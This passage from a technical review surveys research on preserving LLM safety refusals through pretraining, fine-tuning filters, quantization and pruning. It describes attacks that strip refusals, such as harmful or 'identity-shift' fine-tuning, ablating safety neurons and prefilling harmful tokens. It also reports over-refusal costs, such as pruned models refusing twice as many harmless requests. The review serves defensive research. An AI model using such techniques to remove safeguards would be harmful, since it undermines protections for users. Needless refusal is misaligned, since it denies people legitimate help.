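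A third model, which had read extra documents about AI systems that behave badly, also chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model after the same post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, familiarity with these dilemmas may matter in addition to the good example.

The added documents lowered the average on seven capability tests from 49% to 45%. Adding a tenth as many documents in a short run at the end of pretraining lowered it only to 47% and kept most of the benefit. Each recipe had only one run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The benefit survived what the team calls "benign capability tampering", but the documents did not stop models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly unsafe data. The post-training included no RL, and picking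 the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

Another approach is to label the pretraining text. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing unsafe text is not enough, because models can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. The paper shows this with a small model that learns which invented drugs cause which outcomes. Even when the training text never named a harmful outcome first and then a drug that causes it, the model, after harmless fine-tuning, answered 43.2% of requests for such a drug. Removing every mention of harmful outcomes almost eliminated these answers but cut accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

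Their alternative keeps the text and adds safety labels to it. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier labels each segment as safe or unsafe. They put an end-of-text marker after each unsafe label, so the model learns to stop there. The SFT data carry the same labels. The main experiment used a 1.7B model and 100 billion tokens.

The team then fine-tuned this model on either school mathematics or harmful answers. It complied with 0% of harmful requests after the mathematics and 7% after the harmful answers, compared with more than 75% for a standard model fine-tuned on the harmful answers. In these tests, the team mixed about 30 of each model's original SFT examples into the new data and started each of the labelled model's replies with the marker that opens a safety label. Without these two measures, the labelled model's compliance rose to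 20.8% after the mathematics and 79.5% after the harmful answers. A company that hosts the model can apply both measures, but it cannot make people who download the weights do so.

Li and colleagues also trained a model that saw the labels only in post-training. Its safety held up about as well after harmless fine-tuning, so the pretraining labels made a clear difference to how well safety held up only when the fine-tuning data were harmful. The pretraining labels also helped the model judge safety itself. With them, it caught 91.2% of unsafe answers instead of 80.4%, though the share of its warnings that were correct fell from 97.8% to 94.9%. The team reports no loss of general capability, but the method requires a developer to label the whole pretraining set and the model to write labels throughout its replies.

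Safety mid-training comes later, between pretraining and post-training. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 185,000 prompts, about a quarter of them unsafe. For each prompt, the base model writes a short document on the goal of the request, the relevant facts, the possible consequences of answering and the best way to respond. It then writes out its reasoning from these points to an answer. A larger model filters out poor results, and the base model trains on the rest, about 200 million tokens. Harmless and unsafe prompts go through the same steps, which is meant to make safety part of the model's ordinary reasoning.

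The table shows average attack success rates, in percent, for three Qwen3 models. "General SFT" means fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples with no safety data. The third row uses documents from the alignment pretraining study instead of the new ones.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 30.4 | 34.1 | 25.4 |
| General SFT | 26.3 | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| Alignment pretraining documents, then general SFT | 28.0 | 14.5 | 18.0 |
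| Safety mid-training | 8.4 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Safety mid-training, then general SFT | 11.2 | 7.6 | 5.1 |

The mid-trained models kept nearly all of their safety, but general SFT was an easy test because it made the base models safer too. In earlier sections, fine-tuning on harmless data often made models much less safe. One likely reason for the difference is that the SFT answers followed the same pattern of goals, facts and consequences as the mid-training data. The third row is also not a fair test of alignment pretraining, because its documents are about how AI systems should behave, not which requests to refuse.

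The RL results are stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues trained the 4B models on 5,000 prompts that were either all general or half about safety. Leaving out the safety prompts and their rewards lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points for the ordinary model and by only 1.4 for the mid-trained one.

Mid-training did not reduce capability. After general SFT, the 4B model averaged 74.9% on the capability tests with mid-training and 59.4% without it, though the model without it had missed a large amount of reasoning training. The model trained on the alignment pretraining documents scored 73.3%. Excess refusal depends on the data mix. When every mid-training prompt was unsafe, attack success fell to zero, but the model refused harmless requests far more often and became less capable.

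The main tests in all three studies involved further training, not quantization or pruning.

### During safety training

Other methods change how safety training itself updates the weights. In *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ordinary safety training comes first, followed by a few steps of zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates the slope of the loss without computing gradients. It shifts all the weights θ by a small random amount βv, measures the loss f, shifts them the same distance the other way and measures again. The estimated slope is

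g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v.

Averaging this over many random directions v gives the slope of a smoothed loss, which is the average of f over the neighbourhood of θ. For small β, the smoothed loss is roughly f(θ) plus ½β² times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Suppose two solutions have the same loss, but the curvatures add up to 100 at one and 1 at the other. With β = 0.1, smoothing adds 0.5 to the first and 0.005 to the second, so training on the smoothed loss favours the flatter solution. Small later changes should also do less damage there, by the curvature formula.

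Liu and colleagues tested an 8B Llama 3 model under quantization and random noise. They first measured how sensitive each layer was to such changes and applied the zeroth-order steps only to the most sensitive layers. These are attack success rates on HarmBench, in percent:

| Change to the model | Original model | After ordinary safety training | After zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
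| 4-bit weights | 21.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7 | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| Noise in the weights | 16.7 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| Noise in the activations | 25.7 | 21.1 | 19.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra round of ordinary safety training. The zeroth-order steps usually added a small further gain, but under weight noise the model became slightly less safe on one of the other two safety measures. Updating only the sensitive layers didn't always help either. With 4-bit weights, updating all layers brought the rate down to 6.7%.

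In a separate comparison, 100 ordinary steps followed by 10 zeroth-order steps gave lower average attack success than 110 ordinary steps. But each zeroth-order step tries only one random direction among a vast number, so ten steps give a very rough estimate of the smoothed loss. The theory is therefore a better explanation of why the method could work than of these particular gains. The zeroth-order stage added 13% to the training time and hardly changed capability, while the ordinary safety training before it lowered capability by about one point. The main experiments did not include later fine-tuning or test for excess refusal.

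A different weakness is that refusal can depend heavily on a small share of a model's neurons, which an attacker with the weights can find and switch off. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, use this weakness to train a more robust model. Their method, ABS-Align, compares the model's responses to pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless. It picks out the 1% of neurons in the tested layers that differ most, switches them off and repeats the search, for five rounds in total. Training then starts again from the intact model:

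1. Freeze all the chosen neurons and switch off the most important ones.
2. Train the rest of the model with DPO to prefer safe answers.
3. At regular intervals, switch off the next most important group, until none of the chosen neurons is active.
4. When training ends, switch them all back on.

By the end of step 3, the model has to refuse without its original safety neurons. The finished model has both those neurons and whatever replaced them.

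To test it, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran the search again on the finished model and removed the neurons it found. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal or useless answer to 1 for a fully useful one, and kept the highest score for each request over five rounds of removal. The average fell from 0.81 to 0.11 for an 8B Llama 3 model and from 0.74 to 0.33 for a 3B one. The 3B model improved the least of the four models. Tripling the number of rounds raised the lower averages only to 0.25 and 0.39.

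Switching off the right neurons was essential. In a 2B Gemma model, the score was 0.71 before training and 0.52 after DPO alone. Switching off random neurons during training gave 0.50, switching off all the safety neurons at once gave 0.38, and the gradual method gave 0.23.

Gemma's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 2% to 4%, while the rates of the other three models stayed level or fell. This test may be too favourable, because the training data included other prompts from the same benchmark. The largest loss on knowledge and reasoning tests was 3.7 points.

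Dashtbani and Dmitrienko say their claims do not cover harmful fine-tuning. Removing selected neurons also differs from rounding every weight or pruning the weights that seem least important. Safety may be less concentrated in some models than in others, since Elluru and colleagues found no small group of safety components in LLaVA.

The order of the training examples can also make safety more robust. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, sort preference pairs from easy to hard. They have the untrained model answer each prompt, convert its answer and the two answers in the pair to vectors, and compute

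m = cos(model's answer, safe answer) − cos(model's answer, unsafe answer).

A high m means the model already answers more like the safe example, so the pair is easy. Training runs in three stages of increasing difficulty, and within each stage the harder pairs become available gradually. After each stage, the trained model replaces the starting checkpoint as DPO's reference model.

The researchers started with three models of 8 or 9 billion weights from which other people had removed the built-in refusals. On three sets of new prompts, the models gave harmful responses an average of 9.9% of the time after the curriculum, compared with 23.5% after ordinary DPO on the same data. The curriculum also made harmful text less likely further into an answer. For tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe answers, it lowered the log-probability of each token by 9.0 on average, which makes a typical token about 8,000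 times less likely. Ordinary DPO lowered it by 3.3, or a factor of about 27. When the researchers forced an 8B Qwen3 model to begin with the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give a harmful response in 23.5% of cases after the curriculum and 60.0% after ordinary DPO.

These unsafe answers came from the same collection as the training data, so the suppression may partly target their style rather than their harm. The better results on new prompts and attacks suggest that style is not the whole explanation. The order of pairs within each stage also mattered, since a version that updated the reference model but shuffled the pairs within each stage did worse on all the new prompt sets.

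The curriculum lowered MMLU scores by 0.9 to 3.0 points and left refusals of harmless prompts near zero. If fine-tuning mainly removes the opening words of a refusal, a model that resists harmful text further into its reply should lose less safety. Kumar and colleagues did not test this prediction, since their experiments covered new prompts and attacks but no later changes to the weights.

### During later fine-tuning

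A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can also remove dangerous examples from a customer's data. Some harmless-looking examples weaken refusals too, and filtering for harmful content misses them. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how each example would change the model's safety. The provider first fine-tunes on all the data and tests the resulting model. If the model fails, the provider scores every example, removes those with high scores, and fine-tunes the original model again.

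The score uses one harmful prompt as a probe. Let S be the model's raw score for starting its reply with "I", as in "I can't help with that", minus its raw score for "Sure". If L is the training loss on an example, the example's harmfulness is roughly

∇L · ∇S,

the inner product of the two gradients. (The full method also allows for how the optimiser changes the training gradient.) Training moves the weights against ∇L, so a positive result means that learning from the example would make "Sure" more likely relative to "I". The method sets its cut-off from the distribution of scores, so nobody has to label the customer's data.

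Hu and colleagues fine-tuned adapters for an 8B Llama 3.1 model on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 examples from one of two harmful sets. The first contained openly harmful answers. The second contained "identity-shift" examples, which weaken safety by changing the role the assistant adopts, without openly harmful content. The table gives attack success rates in percent:

| Defence | Openly harmful examples | Identity-shift examples |
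|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 75 |
| Llama Guard (filters harmful content) | 7 | 53 |
| Added safety examples | 93 | 8 |
| GradShield | 1 | 1 |

GradShield was the only one of these that worked well in both cases, and it did not reduce the quality of the summaries. On other tasks, accuracy was between 3 points lower and 4 points higher than with no defence. Scoring the examples takes about as long as one pass of training, and the provider also has to repeat the fine-tuning. When 90% of the data were openly harmful, attack success was still 25% after two rounds of filtering. The main results do not include refusals of harmless requests.

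These experiments do not show whether filtering would prevent the damage from entirely ordinary data. In the team's measurements, Alpaca examples generally scored lower than the harmful sets. Yet Guo and colleagues found that training on Alpaca alone weakened refusals, even when they chose the examples least aligned with harmful gradients. A score based on gradients at the start of training can miss harm that builds up over many small steps or comes from curvature. If most examples each contribute a little harm, there may be no clear group of bad examples to remove.

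## Can the compression step protect or restore safety?

A compression method that protected refusals by itself would help the intermediaries who repackage open models. Several teams have built such methods. Nearly all of these methods improve the safety score their designers chose, but only one team checked whether its models also refused harmless requests more often.

### What ordinary quantization preserves

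Post-training quantization usually works through a model one layer at a time. The software runs a small sample of text, the calibration set, through the model and records the activations X that reach each layer. If W is the layer's weight matrix and Q stands for rounding, the method tries to minimise

‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²,

the sum of squared differences between the layer's outputs before and after rounding. Methods that round only the weights leave X as it is, and some methods compare the whole model's predictions instead of each layer's outputs.

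Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, argue that this objective is incomplete because it treats all errors of the same size alike. Suppose a layer has two outputs, and only the first affects whether the model refuses. Rounding the weights one way gives errors of 0 and 0.3, for a total squared error of 0.09. Rounding them another way gives errors of 0.2 and 0, for a total of 0.04. Minimizing the objective selects the second rounding, although only that one affects refusals. The calibration text makes this worse. It is often 128 passages from Wikipedia, which give the model nothing to refuse, so errors that matter only for harmful requests have little effect on the objective.

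The ordinary objective still protects safety indirectly, since a model with no rounding error would refuse exactly what the original refuses. Wee and colleagues rounded both the weights and the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits, a harsh setting, and tested it on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. The original model scored 62.6%, and plain rounding reduced this to 37.5%. With OSTQuant, a strong quantization method with no safety objective, the model scored 57.5%. Better ordinary quantization recovered 20 of the 25 lost points, leaving about five for a special safety objective to recover.

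### Changing what the rounding optimises

Their method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ), starts from OSTQuant, which multiplies the weights by a matrix T and the activations by its inverse. Before rounding this changes nothing, because (WT)(T⁻¹X) = WX, but it does change the rounding errors. CAQ learns a T that minimises

KL(p_tuned‖p_quantized) − α · KL(p_base‖p_quantized),

where p_tuned, p_base and p_quantized are the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained model, its pretrained base and the quantized copy. The first term pulls the copy towards the safety-trained model and the other pushes it away from the base. The pull covers the 500 tokens that the safety-trained model finds most likely, and the push covers the 500 on which it differs most from the base. In the main experiments α is 0.75.

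This loss rewards the copy for exaggerating what fine-tuning changed. Suppose a reply has only two possible first words, one refusing and one compliant. The base model gives the refusing word a probability of 0.5, and the safety-trained model gives it 0.6. With α at 0.75, the loss is lowest when the copy gives it 0.9. With α at 1 and the whole vocabulary included, the loss has no lowest value, because it keeps falling as the copy makes the words that fine-tuning discouraged ever less likely. Wee and colleagues state instead that it is lowest when the copy matches the safety-trained model exactly. When they tried this setting, perplexity rose to 69,031, whereas restricting the loss to selected tokens kept it at 8.43. The exaggeration is also limited because T can change only the rounding errors.

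The table compares CAQ with OSTQuant at 4 bits. General accuracy is the average over eleven tests, and all figures are percentages:

| Model | SafetyBench: original | OSTQuant | CAQ | General accuracy: original | OSTQuant | CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 62.3 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 68.7 | 67.0 | 66.4 |

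The safety gains are small, and the largest is on the model whose SafetyBench scores the team used to compare settings. Those scores were also erratic, falling from 58.7% to 58.1% when α rose from 0.2 to 0.5, then rising to 60.1% at 0.75. SafetyBench also tests whether a model chooses the right answer about safety, which is different from refusing a harmful request. The team tested refusals on Qwen2 7B with AdvBench and reports that CAQ gave the best combination of SafetyBench score and resistance to attack. CAQ needs no harmful prompts, but on Wikipedia text the base and safety-trained models probably differ more in style than in safety, so much of the push may have little to do with refusals.

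*Q-realign* does use harmful prompts, and it is meant for models that have already lost safety in fine-tuning. The method first trains a simple classifier, or probe, for each layer of the original safe model. The probe gives an internal state h a score w·h + b, which is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. The quantization step then learns how to scale each channel and where to cut off extreme weights, with a different loss for each kind of prompt:

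- For a harmless prompt, the loss is the ordinary difference between the layer's outputs before and after rounding.
- For a harmful prompt, the loss is λ · log(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), where h is the state after rounding and λ sets the strength of the safety goal.

With λ at 1, a harmful prompt that the probe scores at −2, on the harmless side, has a penalty of 2.13. Raising the score to 0 reduces the penalty to 0.69, and raising it to 3 reduces the penalty to 0.05.

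The paper's main tests rounded weights and activations to 8 bits. After fine-tuning on Alpaca with 10% harmful examples mixed in, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 44.2% of harmful requests, and the repair lowered this to 8.7%. The rate fell from 67.1% to 4.0% in Gemma 2 9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% in Qwen2.5 7B. MMLU scores fell by 0.5 to 2.3 points. When the fine-tuning data were entirely harmless, Llama's harmful rate fell from 3.1% to 0.8%.

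The method works less well at lower precision. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the repaired Llama gave harmful answers 13.6% of the time. With both at 4 bits, the rate fell to 2.9%, but the model became incoherent and its MMLU score was close to chance. The results also depend on the mix of calibration prompts, three-quarters of which were harmful in the main tests. Reducing that share to half raised the rate of harmful answers from 8.7% to 15.8%, while using only harmful prompts ruined the model's language. The paper suggests that a better quantization method might make the repair work at 4 bits.

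### Repairing or protecting individual weights

To repair the drop in safety they measured, Chen and colleagues propose Q-resafe, which trains the model again after quantization. It gives each prompt to the original model and the quantized copy, then uses DPO to train the copy to raise the probability of the original's answer relative to its own. To avoid harming the copy's other abilities, Q-resafe updates only the weights that seem most important for safety. It ranks them by multiplying each weight's size by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were zero, and repeats the ranking as training proceeds. It rounds the changes to the copy's low-precision format.

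Patching lowered the attack success rate of a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 7B from 42.2% to 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for the original model. A patched 4-bit copy of Gemma had a rate less than one percentage point above its original's. At 2 bits, the patched Llama copy still fulfilled 12.4% of harmful requests.

The "safety-critical" weights in these results are the top 60%, a majority. Updating only the top 20% left the attack success rate at 13.9%. On a copy made with QLoRA, ordinary DPO on the same data reached 2.4%, the same as Q-resafe, but took 3.8 GPU-hours instead of 1.2. The safety therefore seems to come from the preference data, while choosing which weights to update seems mainly to save time. Besides improving safety, the patch raised the copy's MT-Bench score from 6.4 to 7.1, above the original's 6.65, and updating every weight raised it to 7.3.

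Wee and colleagues call this kind of patching "fundamentally limited", saying it needs extra curated data, works only on weights and relies on mixed precision, which gives up some of the efficiency quantization is meant to provide. Chen and colleagues' results already answer part of this criticism. The two models write the preference pairs themselves, so nobody has to label them, and ordinary chat prompts are enough. The patched 4-bit Llama takes 3.5 gigabytes, compared with 12.6 for the original. Q-resafe also lowered the attack success rate from 19.2% to 5.2% on a copy made with LLM.int8(), which rounds activations as well as weights.

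The point about mixed precision does apply to the AWQ version of Q-resafe, which skips the training and keeps the critical weights at 16 bits. The original model fulfilled 25.1% of requests and the mixed-precision copy 25.0%, under the same sampling settings that produced AWQ's 42.4% attack success rate. Wee and colleagues did not run Q-resafe with both weights and activations at 4 bits, so their results don't show that patching would fail there.

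*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* relies on mixed precision throughout. For each weight, it calculates

I_safe − β · I_general,

where each I is the average squared gradient of the loss on one kind of text. A weight scores highly if the loss on safety examples is sensitive to it and the loss on general text is not. The method adds a similar score for social bias, keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

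The main experiments keep 60% of the weights at 16 bits, for an average of 11.2 bits per weight. An ordinary 8-bit copy is smaller and loses little safety in most tests. Keeping only 20% of the weights at 16 bits would reduce the average to 6.4 bits. With this smaller share, Llama 3.1 8B still gave fewer harmful answers than the original on two tests, but SafetyBench accuracy fell from 76.5% to 73.8%.

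The results in other languages are the most striking and the hardest to explain. These are the percentages of safe answers to harmful requests:

| Model and language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
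| Qwen2.5 7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

A copy that keeps 60% of the original weights and rounds the others would normally score somewhere between the original and the fully rounded copy, but Llama's Korean score was more than 50 points above both. Protecting weights from rounding cannot explain a score above the original's, because the original has no rounding error. Either rounding the remaining weights happened to make the model much more cautious, or something else differed between the tests.

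The paper also compared its method of choosing weights with Q-resafe's, keeping the selected weights at 16 bits in both cases. Q-resafe's choice gave fewer harmful answers on Do-Not-Answer at all three protection levels, and the new choice gave fewer on HEx-PHI. With 60% of the weights protected, the rates on Do-Not-Answer were 3.8% for Q-resafe's choice and 4.3% for the new one. On HEx-PHI they were 8.3% and 7.3%, a difference of only about three prompts. The new method did better on two tests of bias. This comparison left out Q-resafe's training, so it does not show which complete method is safer.

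### Pruning with safety in mind

Pruning keeps the weights that matter most on its calibration text, so it can remove weights that matter mainly for refusing harmful requests. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, put some of these weights back. (They are not the team that added safety labels to pretraining text.) They worked with models that take images as well as text:

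1. Switch off each attention head, a component that draws information from other parts of the input, and measure how much the model's response to harmful requests changes.
2. Choose the few heads that cause the largest changes.
3. In those heads, restore the pruned weights that rank high for safety and at least fairly high for general usefulness.

The team removed half of each model's weights with Wanda and then applied the repair. The table gives average attack success rates on two tests, and the average score on two tests of image and document understanding, all in percent:

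| Model | Attack success: original | Pruned | Repaired | Usefulness: original | Pruned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9 | 14.5 | 11.0 | 90.8 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8 | 22.2 | 16.8 | 85.9 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | 14.7 | 17.6 | 14.6 | 70.2 | 65.2 | 64.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 15.3 | 18.1 | 17.1 | 71.1 | 65.0 | 64.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama 3) | 12.9 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 75.9 | 70.7 | 70.5 |
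| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.7 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 76.4 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

The repair restored fewer than two in 10,000 pruned weights, so it barely affects the model's size. But it fully restored safety in only one model, the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT, and recovered between 15% and 37% of the lost safety in the others. The gain in the Llama 3 version was seven answers out of 968.

The choice of pruning method mattered more than the repair. Qwen2.5-VL had an attack success rate of 3.1% when pruned with SparseGPT and not repaired, compared with 11.0% when pruned with Wanda and repaired. Its usefulness score was 1.3 points lower with SparseGPT.

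Li and colleagues also tried restoring whole attention heads, which put back 18 to 650 times as many weights but gave slightly worse safety. They suggest that some weights harm safety, but the difference was one or two answers out of 500 on their test.

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, go further and prune a model in order to make it safer. They collect 32 unsafe and 32 safe answers from the model itself. For every weight, they compute Wanda's importance score on each set, counting only the tokens of the answer, and divide the unsafe score by the safe one. A high ratio marks a weight that is more active in unsafe answers. The method removes 10% of the weights in one component, recalculates the scores and repeats until it has removed about 3% of the model. A slower version explores several sequences of removals and keeps the most promising. These are its results,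 with MT-Bench scored out of 10:

| Model | Unsafe answers (%): before | After | Harmless requests refused (%): before | After | MT-Bench: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 1.2 | 22.7 | 46.0 | 8.07 | 7.13 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 20.7 | 3.8 | 21.0 | 41.0 | 8.13 | 7.13 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 24.2 | 4.3 | 17.7 | 25.3 | 8.78 | 7.67 |
| Mistral Small (23B) | 15.8 | 3.8 | 16.3 | 24.3 | 8.90 | 8.06 |

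The method also made Mistral 7B harder to jailbreak. One automated attack succeeded 53.2% of the time before pruning and 17.5% after. The choice of weights to prune matters, because removing 3% from every component in a single pass cut the MT-Bench score to 2.70 and still left 11.2% of answers unsafe.

Si and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as minimal, but the pruned models scored about a point lower on MT-Bench, and Mistral 7B refused twice as many harmless requests. They attribute the result to the removal of small "unsafe" subnetworks left over from pretraining. Their analysis also supports a simpler explanation, that pruning may just have made the model more likely to refuse. The pruned model processed harmful requests much as before, but it assigned a higher probability to the wording of refusals and a lower one to the openings of unsafe answers. Pruning also barely changed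 the time per query, which went from 70.4 to 69.9 milliseconds, so it is better understood as a way of editing a model than as compression.

### Preserving refusals or adding new ones

The six methods start from different models and use different safety tests, so their scores cannot rank them. Their requirements are easier to compare. The times are for models with about 7 billion weights:

| Method | Main setting | Extra data | Reported time |
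|---|---|---|---|
| CAQ | 4-bit weights and activations | The base model and 128 Wikipedia passages | 26 minutes on an A100 (22 for OSTQuant) |
| Q-resafe | 4- or 8-bit weights | Prompts, with answers from the original model and the copy | 1.2 GPU-hours |
| Q-realign | 8-bit weights and activations | 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, plus 1,000 for the probes | 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU |
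| Critical weight protection | 60% of weights at 16 bits, the rest at 4 | 128 examples from each of four datasets | – |
| Restoring pruned weights | Half the weights pruned | Usually 128 harmful and 128 harmless examples with images | – |
| Pruning unsafe behaviour | About 3% of weights pruned | 32 unsafe and 32 safe answers from the model | 8 to 41 minutes |

Most published comparisons cover only some of the relevant methods. Wee and colleagues tested their loss against three ordinary losses in the same software, which is a fair test of the loss, but they did not compare CAQ with any other method designed for safety. *Q-realign* beat several defences against harmful fine-tuning, but its experiments included no other quantization method designed for safety.

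A lower rate of harmful answers also cannot show whether a method preserved the original model's judgement or made the model refuse more requests of every kind. Q-resafe is the best designed to preserve that judgement, because when the original answers a harmless request and the compressed copy refuses, the training favours the original's answer. This works only if the training prompts include such requests, and Chen and colleagues did not measure needless refusals.

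Q-realign carries a greater risk of making the model refuse harmless requests. Its loss for harmful prompts never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing them further to the harmful side, even beyond where the original safe model placed them. The harmless prompts used to keep the model from drifting are ordinary instructions from Alpaca. A question about killing a frozen computer process shares wording with harmful requests, so it could move along with them, and neither the harmful-answer rate nor MMLU would reveal the change.
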